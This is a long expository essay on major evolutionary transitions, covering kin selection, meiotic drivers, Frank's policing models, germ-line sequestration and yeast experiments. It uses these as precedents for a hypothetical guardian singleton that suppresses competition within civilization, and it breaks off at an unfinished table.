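# Major evolutionary transitions as precedents for suppressing competition among the parts of a whole

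## What a major evolutionary transition is

In a major evolutionary transition, units that could reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as one. Genes joined into genomes this way, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. The parts can often still gain by competing with one another, and the whole lasts only while something suppresses that competition. Do these episodes tell us anything about a guardian over civilization? A guardian is a singleton whose task is to stop any actor or rivalry within civilization from destroying it. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could consist of people or machines.

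One example is the origin of mitochondria, the small compartments that supply usable energy to most kinds of cell in the human body. They descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, and today they can reproduce only as part of the cell around them. The body itself is also the product of a transition. A liver cell descends from single-celled organisms, each of which left offspring by dividing. The liver cell still divides, but the genes it carries reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

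The modern study of major transitions starts with the biologist Leo Buss's book *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). Buss argued that the individual animal, which biologists had mostly taken for granted, itself evolved through competition among genetically different cell lines inside developing bodies. He wrote that "the history of life is a history of transitions between different units of selection." A unit of selection is anything that natural selection can sort. Jon Seger, who reviewed the book in 1988, was persuaded that the individual needs explaining. He was less sure that cell lines compete inside embryos, because he doubted that enough mutations arise during development to drive such competition.

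John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry widened the idea in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which gave the field its name and its usual list of transitions.

| Before | After | Do independent reproducers become one? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | No |
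| Simple cells (bacteria and archaea) | Eukaryotic cells, with a nucleus and mitochondria | Yes |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | No, on most recent readings |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies with sterile castes | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Disputed |

The answers in the last column are mixed because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a transition both as a change in how living things store and pass on information and as the loss of independent replication by units that join a larger whole. Okasha, in a philosophical survey also titled *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, keeps only the loss of independence, arguing that it picks out events that really resemble one another. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) likewise leaves out the genetic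 code, sex and language. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), Szathmáry cut sex from the list and added the origin of plastids (the compartments in which plants photosynthesise), but defended the double definition. He argued that new wholes tend to need new kinds of inheritance. For example, a body with tissues is possible only if the daughters of a liver cell are also liver cells. That may well be true, but the narrower definition is more useful for thinking about a guardian because it covers only the cases in which former competitors became parts.

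Of the proposed transitions, human society is the most relevant to a guardian and has the weakest claim to be one. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out that it fails the narrower test, because people have not merged into higher-level individuals. Other scholars propose that human society is, or may yet become, a level of organisation that dominates the people in it as an organism dominates its cells. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes this proposal as controversial. The biologist Stephen Stearns has suggested that humans are stalled partway through a transition. Okasha is wary of this view, noting that natural selection has no foresight and that a middling level of cooperation may be stable and lead no further.

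### Selection within groups and between them

A made-up example shows what a transition has to overcome. Twenty animals live in two groups of ten. Some share food, and the others only take it. Each taker has two offspring, plus one for every sharer in its group. A sharer has one fewer than a taker in the same group, because it gives away some of its food.

Suppose the first group has eight sharers and two takers, and the second has two sharers and eight takers. In the first, each taker leaves ten offspring and each sharer nine. In the second, each taker leaves four and each sharer three. Takers do better in both groups, so the proportion of sharers falls from 80% to 78% in the first and from 20% to 16% in the second. But the first group leaves 92 offspring and the second only 38, so sharers rise from 50% to 60% of the whole population.

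Biologists call competition inside each group within-group selection and competition among groups between-group selection. The takers are cheaters, meaning parts that raise their own reproduction at the expense of the whole. If the two groups stayed isolated for many generations, cheaters would eventually take over both. Sharers keep their overall gain only if new groups keep forming and those groups differ in their mix of sharers and cheaters.

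Relatedness, or *r*, measures how much the groups differ. It expresses how much more genetically similar the members of a group are than members of the population at large. In the example, *r* is 0.36, the fraction of all the genetic variation that lies between the groups. If each group had five sharers, *r* would be 0. The groups would be identical, so there would be no selection between them, and sharers would drop from 50% to 46%. If all ten sharers were in one group and all ten takers in the other, *r* would be 1, and no taker would have a sharer to exploit.

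Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours a helpful trait when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *B* is the number of offspring the recipients gain and *C* is the number the helper loses. A sharer in the example loses one offspring and adds one for each of the ten members of its group, itself included, so *B* is 10 and *C* is 1. At *r* = 0.36, *rB* − *C* is 3.6 − 1 = 2.6, so selection favours sharing.

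Another way to protect cooperation is policing, which means any behaviour or mechanism that stops parts from gaining by competing with one another. Honeybee workers, for instance, destroy eggs that other workers have laid. If something in the two groups of animals took away the taker's one-offspring advantage, within-group selection would stop, however closely related the animals were. Okasha credits Buss with first stressing the general requirement that selection among the wholes must "trump" selection among their parts for a transition to succeed.

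*The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) describes a simulation of the origin of life that has the same structure as the invented animals. It models protocells, primitive compartments that grow and divide. Some contain replicators, molecules that multiply by copying. Certain replicators help their protocell reproduce, while others are parasites, which use their neighbours' copying machinery and contribute nothing. When replicators can copy themselves much faster than the protocell divides, the parasites multiply and use up the resources needed for division. Protocells without replicators then outcompete the infected ones, and the parasites die with their protocells. When copying happens once per division, protocells with helpful replicators win and eventually carry no parasites.

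In the simulations, selection among protocells could overcome the parasites only if each protocell divided its replicators between its two daughters at random. Some daughters then happened to receive no parasites, and selection could favour them. When protocells shared the replicators out evenly at each division, parasites took over and every protocell that carried replicators died out.

### Joining relatives and joining strangers

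In 1997, the biologist David Queller divided the transitions into fraternal and egalitarian, and most later writers have kept his terms. A fraternal transition joins relatives, such as cells in a body or insects in a colony. An egalitarian transition joins unlike partners, such as the two microbes that became the eukaryotic cell, or different genes on a chromosome.

A part can evolve to give up its own reproduction if its relatives in the whole still reproduce. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells of the same body carry the same genes, so a gene that makes skin cells sterile can still spread. A mitochondrion has no such relative in the cell's nucleus, so its line would end if it stopped reproducing. Queller's lecture slides, *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, therefore list reproductive division of labour as a mark of fraternal transitions but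 not of egalitarian ones. The two kinds of transition also differ in the first advantage of joining, which is greater numbers for relatives that do the same things and a combination of different abilities for unlike partners.

Something other than kinship must therefore limit competition among unlike partners. Queller suggests mutual dependence, and Szathmáry suggests fair reproduction, in which neither partner can multiply at the other's expense. Most people in a state are not close kin, so the egalitarian cases seem the better precedent for a guardian, although people are far more alike than a bacterium and its host.

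How often each kind of transition has occurred depends on how strictly one counts. Koonin infers from the repeated origins of multicellular life and insect societies that fraternal transitions are relatively easy. Okasha cites an estimate of at least sixteen origins for multicellularity alone. Koonin thinks egalitarian transitions are even more common, because he counts every mutually beneficial partnership between species. West and colleagues would exclude many of these partnerships. Beans and clover, for example, house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, but the plants can grow without the bacteria, and some of the bacteria cheat.

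### From a cooperative group to a single organism

Most species that cooperate never become parts of anything larger. To explain why, West and colleagues divide a transition into two steps. In the first, a cooperative group forms. Cooperating must bring some practical benefit, such as safety from predators, and the benefit must go to the cooperators or their relatives. In the second, the group becomes an integrated whole. Its members coordinate by signalling, and they become so specialised that they cannot reproduce without one another. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, adds a maintenance stage between the two, in which the group has to stay stable before it can change.

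West and colleagues set two conditions for the second step to be complete. The parts must be mutually dependent, so that they can replicate only within the whole, and conflict among them must be negligible, so that a biologist can treat the whole as a single organism built to maximise its own fitness. A group can meet one condition without the other. Social aphids have negligible conflict but aren't mutually dependent, because they can breed without their soldiers. In *Melipona* bees, which do depend on their colonies, conflict remains because too many females try to become queens. Some slime moulds meet neither condition. They spend most of their lives as separate cells and gather into a stalked body only in hard times, when some strains cheat. According to West and colleagues, humans also meet neither condition.

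Negligible conflict is a much stricter requirement than Hamilton's rule. Under the rule, cooperation can evolve despite low relatedness if the benefit is large enough, but the members can still be in conflict over who should reproduce. West and colleagues argue that the conflict over whether to help disappears when a helper is as closely related to the young it helps to raise as it would be to its own. This is true in a clone, where both relatednesses are 1, and among the offspring of a pair that mates for life, where both are ½. They report that complex bodies and insect societies have evolved only from these two kinds of group.

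They conclude that policing played a limited part in the transitions within species, because clones and families with monogamous parents had little or no competition to suppress. The main exception is egg-eating in certain bees, wasps and ants. Theory also suggests that policing tends to stop short of suppressing competition completely, because each further increase in policing brings a smaller benefit. This makes biology an awkward model for a guardian, which would have no such kinship to draw on and would have to work by policing or by making people depend on one another.

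Bourke thinks this sort of account underrates conflict. He is responding to a recent book by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who gives conflict an even smaller role at the start of a transition. Bourke accepts that the first bodies had no conflict among their cells, because they were small clones. But he adds that this was possible only because earlier mechanisms had already curbed competition among the genes inside each cell. He argues that insect families had conflicts from the start, for example over which daughter would replace a failing queen. His point about genes seems right, and it matters here because the genes in a genome are mostly unlike one another, so kinship cannot have prevented conflict among them.

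Neither side claims that competition ends completely. Koonin writes that once a new whole emerges, selection among its parts is "partially suppressed but not eliminated". His example is mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. All organisms have them and have evolved controls against them. West and colleagues say "negligible" rather than zero for the same reason. A group can meet even their standard for one trait but not for another. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the colony behaves as a single unit when it forages or clears its refuse, but the queen and the workers are in open conflict over how many males and females to raise.

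The surviving cases probably also make transitions look safer than they were. Bourke observes that lineages driven extinct by uncontrolled internal conflict are no longer there to study.

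## Genes in a genome: fair shares and the logic of mutual policing

A lottery suppresses much of the competition among the genes in a genome that kinship cannot. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. When they make eggs or sperm, a kind of cell division called meiosis puts one chromosome from each pair into each egg or sperm cell, with an equal chance for either. If a fly has 100 offspring, a gene on one of its chromosomes will reach about 50 of them, and so will the rival version on the partner chromosome. As long as the lottery is fair, either version can leave more copies only if the fly has more offspring.

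The biologist Egbert Leigh used this reasoning in 1971 to explain why genomes hold together. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, describes fair meiosis as perhaps the first biological problem understood this way. He likens the lottery to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. He also warns that the comparison can mislead. Genes choose nothing, and their "interests" are shorthand for what natural selection favours.

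### Genes that cheat the lottery

Some genes, called meiotic drivers, get into more than half of their carrier's offspring. Suppose a driver gets into all of them, but harms the carrier so that the carrier has 60 offspring instead of 100. The driver reaches 60 offspring where a fair gene would have reached 50, so it spreads even though every carrier is worse off. A driver on a sex chromosome can do even more damage. If a driver on the X chromosome kills all the sperm that carry a Y, its male carriers have only daughters. According to *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency*, early mathematical models predicted that such drivers would take over and then wipe out the population because there would be too few matings.

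Drivers are often much rarer than this would suggest. One of the best-studied is *Segregation Distorter*, which is on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It kills sperm that carry the partner chromosome if the partner has enough copies of a certain repeated DNA sequence. In a male with no protection, it reaches every offspring. It occurs in most populations of this species worldwide, but at a frequency below 10% in each.

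To find out why, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, tested 90 inbred strains of flies from North Carolina. Only two strains seemed to have lost the sequence that the driver attacks. Seventy-four of the other 88 carried genes that weakened the driver. About half of the strains had such a suppressor on the X chromosome, and the researchers found others on the second and third chromosomes.

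They also found that males with both the driver and one strong suppressor had 225 offspring on average, while males with the driver alone had 104. This advantage is large enough to explain why suppressors spread where the driver is present. It may not explain all suppressors, since they are also common in a Texas population that has no *Segregation Distorter*.

### A parliament with no police force

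Leigh had a general explanation for suppression. A driver often carries harmful genes along with it, because its neighbours on the chromosome share its advantage. Genes elsewhere in the genome then end up in weaker offspring. If a mutation in one of them blocks the driver, that gene escapes some of the harm and leaves more copies. Leigh wrote in 1977 that it was "as if we had to do with a parliament of genes", in which the many stop "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the "commonwealth".

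No gene in this parliament supervises the rest. The suppressors of *Segregation Distorter* are on at least three different chromosomes, and each could spread because it left more copies of itself. A guardian over civilization, by contrast, would be a single agency policing everyone else. The genome is evidence that a whole can suppress its cheaters without such an agency, at least when cheating harms most of the parts.

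Leigh's argument leaves open whether suppressors arise quickly enough and whether they deal with every kind of cheater. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled genes that gain by distorting some trait of the organism. For example, a gene on the Y chromosome would gain if its carrier had more sons than daughters. They call all the genes that would gain from the same distortion the cabal, and the rest of the genome the commonwealth.

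In the model, a suppressor spreads whenever it harms the organism less than the distortion does. Weak distorters therefore survive, but they do little harm. Suppressors spread against strong distorters, which then lose their advantage and disappear, and the strongest generally disappear fastest. Selection also tends to make weak distorters stronger, because a gene that distorts more usually gains more, so many of them become strong enough for suppressors to spread.

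Scott and West then let new distorters and suppressors keep arising by mutation. Suppose both arise at the same rate per gene, and call the fraction of the genome in the cabal *θ*. For distortions harmful enough to provoke suppression, the average distortion over time is about *θ*/(1 − *θ*) of its full strength. In human females, the genes that would gain from an excess of daughters make up about 4% of the genome, so the average would also be about 4% of full strength. For the Y chromosome of the fruit fly, it would be about 0.1%. If the cabal were half the genome, the formula would give full distortion. The majority prevails because it has more places where a useful mutation can occur. Genome size and the overall mutation rate don't change the average, because they speed up both sides equally.

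The model assumes that suppression reduces fitness very little, which seems reasonable for genes. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, for example, a suppressor called *nmy* destroys the RNA messages of a driver called *Dox*, and Scott and West judge the reduction to be negligible. The model does not cover some cheaters, such as *Segregation Distorter*, which gains by killing rival sperm and not by distorting a trait.

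Some drivers have also escaped suppression by the rest of the genome. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* explains that selection favours an equal chance of transmission for genes that recombine freely, meaning that paired chromosomes can swap them. *Segregation Distorter* and a similar driver in mice sit inside inversions, flipped stretches of chromosome that block such swaps. This keeps each driver together with a version of its target that is resistant to it. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some drivers have stayed at stable frequencies for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, report new evidence that *Stellate*, a fruit fly driver that geneticists had long regarded as a relic, is still active. They consider it an open question whether humans have any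 drivers.

A gene that suppresses a driver can itself be selfish. Yeast reproduces by spores, and *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene that protects a spore from a driver's poison only if the spore inherits the gene. Unlike the *nmy* suppressor, which also benefits sperm that do not carry it, the yeast gene leaves the other spores to die and gains from their deaths. Selection can thus favour a suppressor for the advantage it gains, whether or not it restores fairness.

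### Frank's model of mutual policing

When policing is expensive, each part may do better by leaving it to the others. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, built a simple model of this problem. The members of a group share a resource, and each has a level of selfishness, *z*, which is the effort it puts into taking a larger share. The group's average is *z̄*. Without policing, a member's fitness is

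*w* = (*z*/*z̄*) × (1 − *z̄*)

The first factor is the member's share of the resource relative to an average member's. The second is the group's output, which selfishness reduces. A member twice as selfish as average gets twice the average share, but if average selfishness reaches 1, the group has no output to share.

Now suppose that a mutation makes a member slightly more selfish. Some of its relatives in the group carry the mutation too, so the group's average rises by *r* times as much. (Frank counts the member itself as part of its group, so *r* is 1/*n* in a group of *n* unrelated members.) For each unit of extra selfishness, the member gains (1 − *r*)(1 − *z*)/*z* from its larger share and loses *r* from the fall in output. These are equal when

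*z*\* = 1 − *r*

Selfishness settles at this level, where fitness is 1 − *z*\*, which equals *r*. If *r* is 0.4, selfishness settles at 0.6 and fitness is 0.4, so competition destroys 60% of what the group could have produced.

Frank then lets each member put an amount *a*, from 0 to 1, into policing, at a cost of *c* per unit. If the average amount is *ā*, the group divides that fraction of the resource equally, and its members compete for the rest:

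*w* = [*ā* − *ca* + (1 − *ā*)(*z*/*z̄*)] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

Policing also reduces the damage to output, which is why (1 − *ā*) appears in the second factor.

Could policing spread in a group that has none? For each unit of policing, a member pays *c* times the group's output. Output is *r* at this point, so the cost is *cr*. Its relatives police too, so average policing rises by *r*, and each unit of average policing saves an amount *z* of output. The benefit is therefore *rz*, or *r*(1 − *r*). This exceeds *cr* when

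*r* < 1 − *c*

With *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, the benefit is 0.24 and the cost is 0.08, so policing spreads. If every member polices fully, competition does no damage and fitness is 1 − *c*, or 0.8. That is twice the fitness without policing, even though the group spends a fifth of its potential output on policing.

Oddly, the condition implies that policing spreads more easily among less closely related members. The table shows why, with *c* at 0.2 throughout.

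| Relatedness (*r*) | Selfishness without policing | Fitness without policing | Fitness with full policing | Does policing spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |

Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing would do them more harm than good. This agrees with West and colleagues' view that policing played only a limited part in the transitions that joined close kin.

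### Fair rules and fierce competitors

Once policing has started to spread, how far does it go? At any level of policing, selection pushes it up or down according to the sign of

*rz*(1 − *ca*) − *c*[1 − (1 − *a*)*z*]

When policing is complete, *a* is 1 and the expression becomes *rz*(1 − *c*) − *c*. It is positive only if *z* is above *c*/[*r*(1 − *c*)], which is 0.625 in the example. Selfishness started just below that, at 0.6, so if it stayed there, policing would stop at about 95%.

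But selfishness rises as policing spreads. Policing reduces a member's gain from selfishness and the resulting harm to the group by the same proportion. It also leaves the group with more output, so any extra share is worth more. As policing approaches completion, selfishness evolves towards (1 − *r*)/[*r*(1 − *c*)], which is about 1.9 in the example, and selection still favours full policing.

As a result, selection favours members that help enforce a fair division while also trying to get more than their fair share. A member benefits when the rules restrain everyone else, and also from whatever competition the rules still allow. Policing depends on this selfishness, because selection would begin to reduce policing if selfishness fell below 0.625. In Frank's 2003 version of the model, competitive effort directly reduces a member's fitness, and as that reduction grows, selfishness and policing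 both decline.

This makes it dangerous to remove policing suddenly. Frank compares the members of a policed group to deep-sea fish, which have a high internal pressure to match the water around them and explode if brought to the surface. In the example, a group that had never had policing would keep 40% of its potential output, while a group with selfishness at 1.9 that suddenly lost its policing would keep nothing. People under a guardian would not necessarily become more competitive in this way, but the model gives a reason to ask how they would behave if the guardian failed.

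Many bacteria carry plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves separately from the chromosome and can police one another. If plasmids multiply too fast, they slow the growth of the cell on which they all depend. Plasmids of one kind police copying by producing an inhibitor that slows it for every plasmid in the cell. Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, point out that a plasmid could cheat by making its share of the inhibitor while responding to it less than the others do. In their model, stable restraint requires a second trait, which they call obedience, to evolve alongside policing. Selection within a cell favours disobedient plasmids, but competition among cells disfavours them because the cells that carry them grow more slowly.

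Policing may not stay evenly shared. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, extended the model to groups in which some members are stronger or richer than others. The same amount of policing uses up a smaller fraction of a rich member's fitness. Small differences in resources therefore produce large differences in policing, and members only somewhat poorer than average soon stop policing altogether. In Frank's words, "the well endowed take over social control." A system that begins with everyone policing everyone else can thus end with a few members doing most of the policing, which is closer to a guardian than the parliament of genes is. But Frank assumes that police divide the resource equally, so the model can't be used to predict whether powerful police would stay fair.

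### How far groups get in practice

Frank calculated where evolution would eventually settle. *The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) uses a model with explicit genes to track how a population gets there. Brandvain and Wade applied Frank's fitness formula to families of full siblings and half-siblings, and confirmed his condition for policing to spread. But they also found many stable states short of his end point. Police and non-police can coexist, with the non-police benefiting from order without losing any fitness to policing. Highly competitive and less competitive members can also coexist.

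New mutations can move the population out of these states, but mutations for policing and for competitiveness have to arise in a suitable order. Brandvain and Wade estimate that reaching Frank's optimum takes on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate. If a suitable mutation arose once in 10,000 generations, that would be about 100 million generations. They conclude that few species will last long enough. The figure of 0.8 for a fully policed group is therefore better read as a limit than as a prediction about real groups.

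They also correct the idea that policing is an alternative to kin selection. Within a group, selection always works against members who give up some of their own fitness to police others, because the whole group shares the benefit. Policing spreads only because groups with more of it do better than other groups. This is a problem for the analogy with a guardian if there is only one group. For a given level of competition, selection for policing is stronger among closer relatives. Frank found stronger selection for policing at low relatedness because members who are less related compete more, which makes policing more valuable.

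*Repression of competition favours cooperation* (Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues, 2010) reports the first direct experimental test of whether repressing competition makes cooperation spread, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The bacterium releases molecules that gather iron, which neighbouring cells can also use, so a strain that doesn't make the molecules can cheat. The cheating strain grew 37% less than the cooperators on its own, but outnumbered them by about 1.6 to 1 after growing in an equal mixture.

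Each experimental population consisted of 18 small cultures, six with cooperators, six with cheats and six with both. After a day's growth, the researchers spread each culture on a plate and picked colonies to start the next 18 cultures, two colonies for each. More productive plates supplied more colonies. In the control treatment, the chance of picking a cheat from a mixed plate matched the share of cheats on it. In the other treatment, the researchers gave cheats and cooperators equal chances, as fair meiosis does for paired chromosomes, so a cheat gained nothing by outgrowing its neighbours. They repeated the cycle 12 times, with four populations in each treatment.

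With competition repressed, cooperators made up 95.8% of the final colonies on average, and they took over completely in three of the four populations. In the control treatment they made up 36.1%. Relatedness was about the same in both treatments, so it cannot explain the difference. Hamilton's rule accounts for the result well. In the control treatment, *rB* − *C* was 0.01, very close to zero, where selection favours neither side. The fair lottery removed the cost of cooperating, which raised *rB* − *C* to 0.18.

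The experiment was small, and the control average came from only three populations. The researchers left out the fourth, in which the cooperators changed, apparently by mutation, and could then outcompete the cheats. Simulations using growth rates from two of their earlier experiments support the main result. Cooperators almost disappeared without the fair lottery and took over almost completely with it.

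However, the researchers imposed the fairness themselves, and enforcing it took no resources from the bacteria. The experiment therefore tests what repression does once it exists, not whether the members of a group would evolve it or could sustain it with their own resources. In that respect the researchers resembled an external guardian more than a parliament of genes. The cultures still competed with one another, and cooperators spread under the fair lottery because their cultures were more productive.

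## Cells in a body: how multicellular life holds its cells together

Those bacteria competed fairly only because researchers ran the lottery, whereas an animal's body has to restrain its own cells. It may contain trillions of them, and any one can cheat by dividing faster than its neighbours. Some of the body's defences remove the genetic differences that selection among cells would act on. Others remove the reward for cheating or destroy the cheaters.

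### How a body restrains its cells

Most animals begin as a single cell, the fertilised egg. This bottleneck removes genetic variation among the body's cells. A mutation that makes a parent's skin cell divide too fast dies with the parent, but if the mutation is in the egg, every cell in the offspring inherits it. The mutant cells then have no cooperative neighbours to exploit, and the body competes badly with other bodies.

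But new mutations arise as the body grows. Michod (1997), in *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Individuality*, modelled bodies whose cells have a fixed time in which to divide. Forty rounds of division turn one cell into about a trillion. Suppose a cell mutates in the first round and its descendants divide 10% faster. While normal cells go through the other 39 rounds, the mutants go through almost 43, so the mutant cell ends up with about 15 times as many descendants as a normal one. This advantage grows with each round, so the single-cell bottleneck protects small bodies much better than large ones. Michod found that cooperation could stay at a low level even though every body started from one cell.

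Many animals also set aside the germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in embryonic development. This removes the largest reward for cheating, because a cell outside the germ line cannot contribute to the next generation, however much it multiplies. It also reduces variation, since a germ line that divides less often picks up fewer mutations. In the model in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, a germ line helps cooperation for this reason, by making a non-cooperating cell less likely to found a new group.

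A cheater outside the germ line can still multiply until the body dies, but limits on division reduce how much it can gain. In most human cells, telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, shorten with each division, and cells grown in the laboratory typically stop after 40 to 60 rounds. Fifty rounds would turn one cell into a quadrillion, so this loose limit mainly restrains lineages that have already divided many times. A fixed adult size also reduces the reward for cheating. Michod points out that when growth is open-ended, fast-dividing cheaters produce a larger adult, which partly makes up for the harm they do.

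The layout of some tissues removes variation after it arises. In the lining of the human gut, long-lived stem cells sit at the bottom of tiny pits. Their daughters divide a few more times as they move up to the surface, where they die or fall off. A mutation in one of these daughters usually leaves the body within about a week, which gives a fast-dividing lineage little time to spread. Only mutations in the stem cells, which are a small minority of the cells, are likely to last.

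Programmed cell death and immune surveillance destroy cheaters. A cell with badly damaged DNA can dismantle itself, and signals from other cells can trigger the same process. Immune cells, which the body allows to compete among themselves, also kill cells that display abnormal proteins. Because cells cannot be deterred, killing a cheater helps only by removing it before its descendants spread, whereas a guardian over people could achieve a good deal by threat alone. All these mechanisms sometimes fail, which results in cancer.

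### Michod's account of fitness transfer

In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod uses a two-gene model to explain how a germ line could evolve while cells were still competing. The first gene makes a cell either a cooperator or a defector. Groups with more cooperators leave more offspring, but defectors divide faster, and mutation keeps turning cooperators into defectors. The second gene changes how the group develops, for example by setting aside a germ line.

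In Michod's main example, defectors divide 10% faster, the chance of mutating into one is 0.3% per division, and development allows 40 rounds of division. A group founded by a single cooperator ends up with about 40% defectors. If the group has a germ line that goes through only five rounds, about 2% of the germ cells are defectors. Nearly all the groups that grow from these cells are therefore cooperative and productive, and the gene for the germ line spreads along with the cooperators, despite its disadvantages. Cooperators rise from almost none of the population to more than 90%. The mutation rate is far too high for a single real gene, although many genes can affect cooperation. Michod offers the model as an aid to thinking rather than a reconstruction of the past.

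Michod describes this change as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group. For example, volvocine algae, which are green algae that live singly or in colonies, swim with whip-like flagella that get in the way of reproducing. In a colony, a cell that keeps its flagella for longer helps to move its neighbours at the expense of its own reproduction. In *Pleodorina starrii*, some cells have specialised completely in jobs such as swimming. Michod measures the change by a cell's "counterfactual fitness", the fitness it would have if it left the group. For specialised cells this falls towards zero, even though the group's fitness may be high. The swimmers can't reproduce, and a fully specialised germ cell would not survive well alone.

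Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, object that no fitness is transferred from cells to bodies. If bodies keep the same average number of cells, then over many generations the number of cells can grow only as fast as the number of bodies. Fitness at the two levels must therefore be equal when measured over the same period. Cells in a body divide more slowly in the short term, but their lineage lasts longer because the body survives. This seems right, and Michod himself concedes that "transfer" may wrongly suggest a fixed quantity of fitness. His idea of counterfactual fitness is still useful for thinking about a guardian, because it shows that a whole can flourish while its parts lose the ability to live without it.

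### Did relatedness or policing do more?

Most biologists explain the sterility of body cells by kinship, since the germ line carries the same genes. Stencel and Suárez (2021) argue in *Do Somatic Cells Really Sacrifice Themselves?* that coercion is often the better explanation. They imagine identical twins who are both so ill that one can survive only with the other's organs. One twin might volunteer to die, or the parents might have her killed in her sleep. The same genes survive in both cases, but the twin who dies is an altruist only if she volunteered.

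Stencel and Suárez argue that body cells are more like the twin killed in her sleep. In mice, signals from neighbouring tissue turn a small set of embryonic cells into the germ line. In zebrafish, four early cells inherit material from the egg that makes them germ cells. A cell's position therefore determines what it and all its descendants will become. Stencel and Suárez add that the immune system and other cells kill cells that escape control, and they describe cancer as an adaptation against coercion rather than as cheating.

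The comparison with the twins is not entirely convincing, because the cells that send the signals have the same genes as the cells that receive them, and a receiving cell's own genes determine how it responds. A gene that makes cells both send and act on such a signal can spread because the germ line carries it too, which is kin selection again. Stencel and Suárez also acknowledge that a separate germ line and complex specialisation always occur with high relatedness. But they are mainly concerned with how bodies last, not how they began, and their case about how bodies last is a good one. Cells become less alike as mutations build up, and Michod's figures show how much damage this can do in a large body. Relatedness probably mattered more when bodies first evolved, and policing became more important as they grew larger and lived longer.

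The historical evidence for the role of relatedness is strong but indirect. In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) report that multicellularity has evolved more than 50 times, but that complex bodies have come only from clonal groups, as West and colleagues also found. Habitat might explain this pattern instead, because clonal groups have evolved more often in water, and groups that gather from separate cells more often on land. Experiments can distinguish between the two explanations.

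### Yeast cells that stay together

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, or later in the experiment spun them briefly in a centrifuge, and moved only the yeast at the bottom to fresh liquid. This favored clusters, which sink faster than single cells. After 60 transfers, branching clusters, which the researchers called snowflakes, dominated all ten populations. These clusters were 34% fitter than single cells under this selection, and apparently about 10% less fit without it.

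A snowflake yeast cluster forms when daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces this to a single mutation. As a cluster grows, mechanical strain breaks off branches, and all the cells in a branch descend from the cell at its base. Each new cluster therefore passes through a one-cell bottleneck because of the way clusters are shaped, without any adaptation against cheaters.

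Ratcliff and colleagues then gave nine snowflake populations 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle. After 35 transfers, those given 5 minutes settled 20% faster than the others, and their clusters grew to more than twice the ancestral size before reproducing. Selection was now changing traits of whole clusters. In the original experiment, large clusters had also evolved higher rates of programmed cell death. Dead cells seem to act as weak points where branches break off; they are not cheaters being punished. In one population, offspring shrank from 40% of the parent's size to under 20%, which lets a cluster produce more of them. According to the model in *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, cell death can increase the number of clusters and, in the long run, the number of cells.

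In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues selected for size in 15 populations of snowflake yeast over 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. The other ten stayed microscopic, probably because large clusters do badly when cells compete for scarce oxygen. The giant clusters had longer cells and tangled branches, which held each cluster together even when bonds between cells broke. To check whether separate clusters were merging, the researchers grew red and green versions of one evolved strain together. After five rounds, all 70 clusters they examined were a single colour.

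Clonal groups do not necessarily eliminate free-riders outside them. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes a repeat of the settling experiment with a distantly related yeast. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within ten rounds, but single-celled free-riders persisted.

Pentz and colleagues directly compared the two by evolving 20 populations of snowflake yeast and 20 of "floc" yeast, whose cells clump with whatever floc cells they meet. The two strains started with the same genes except for the changes that made them form groups differently. After 24 weeks of daily growth and settling, the researchers competed both against their own ancestors.

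| | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
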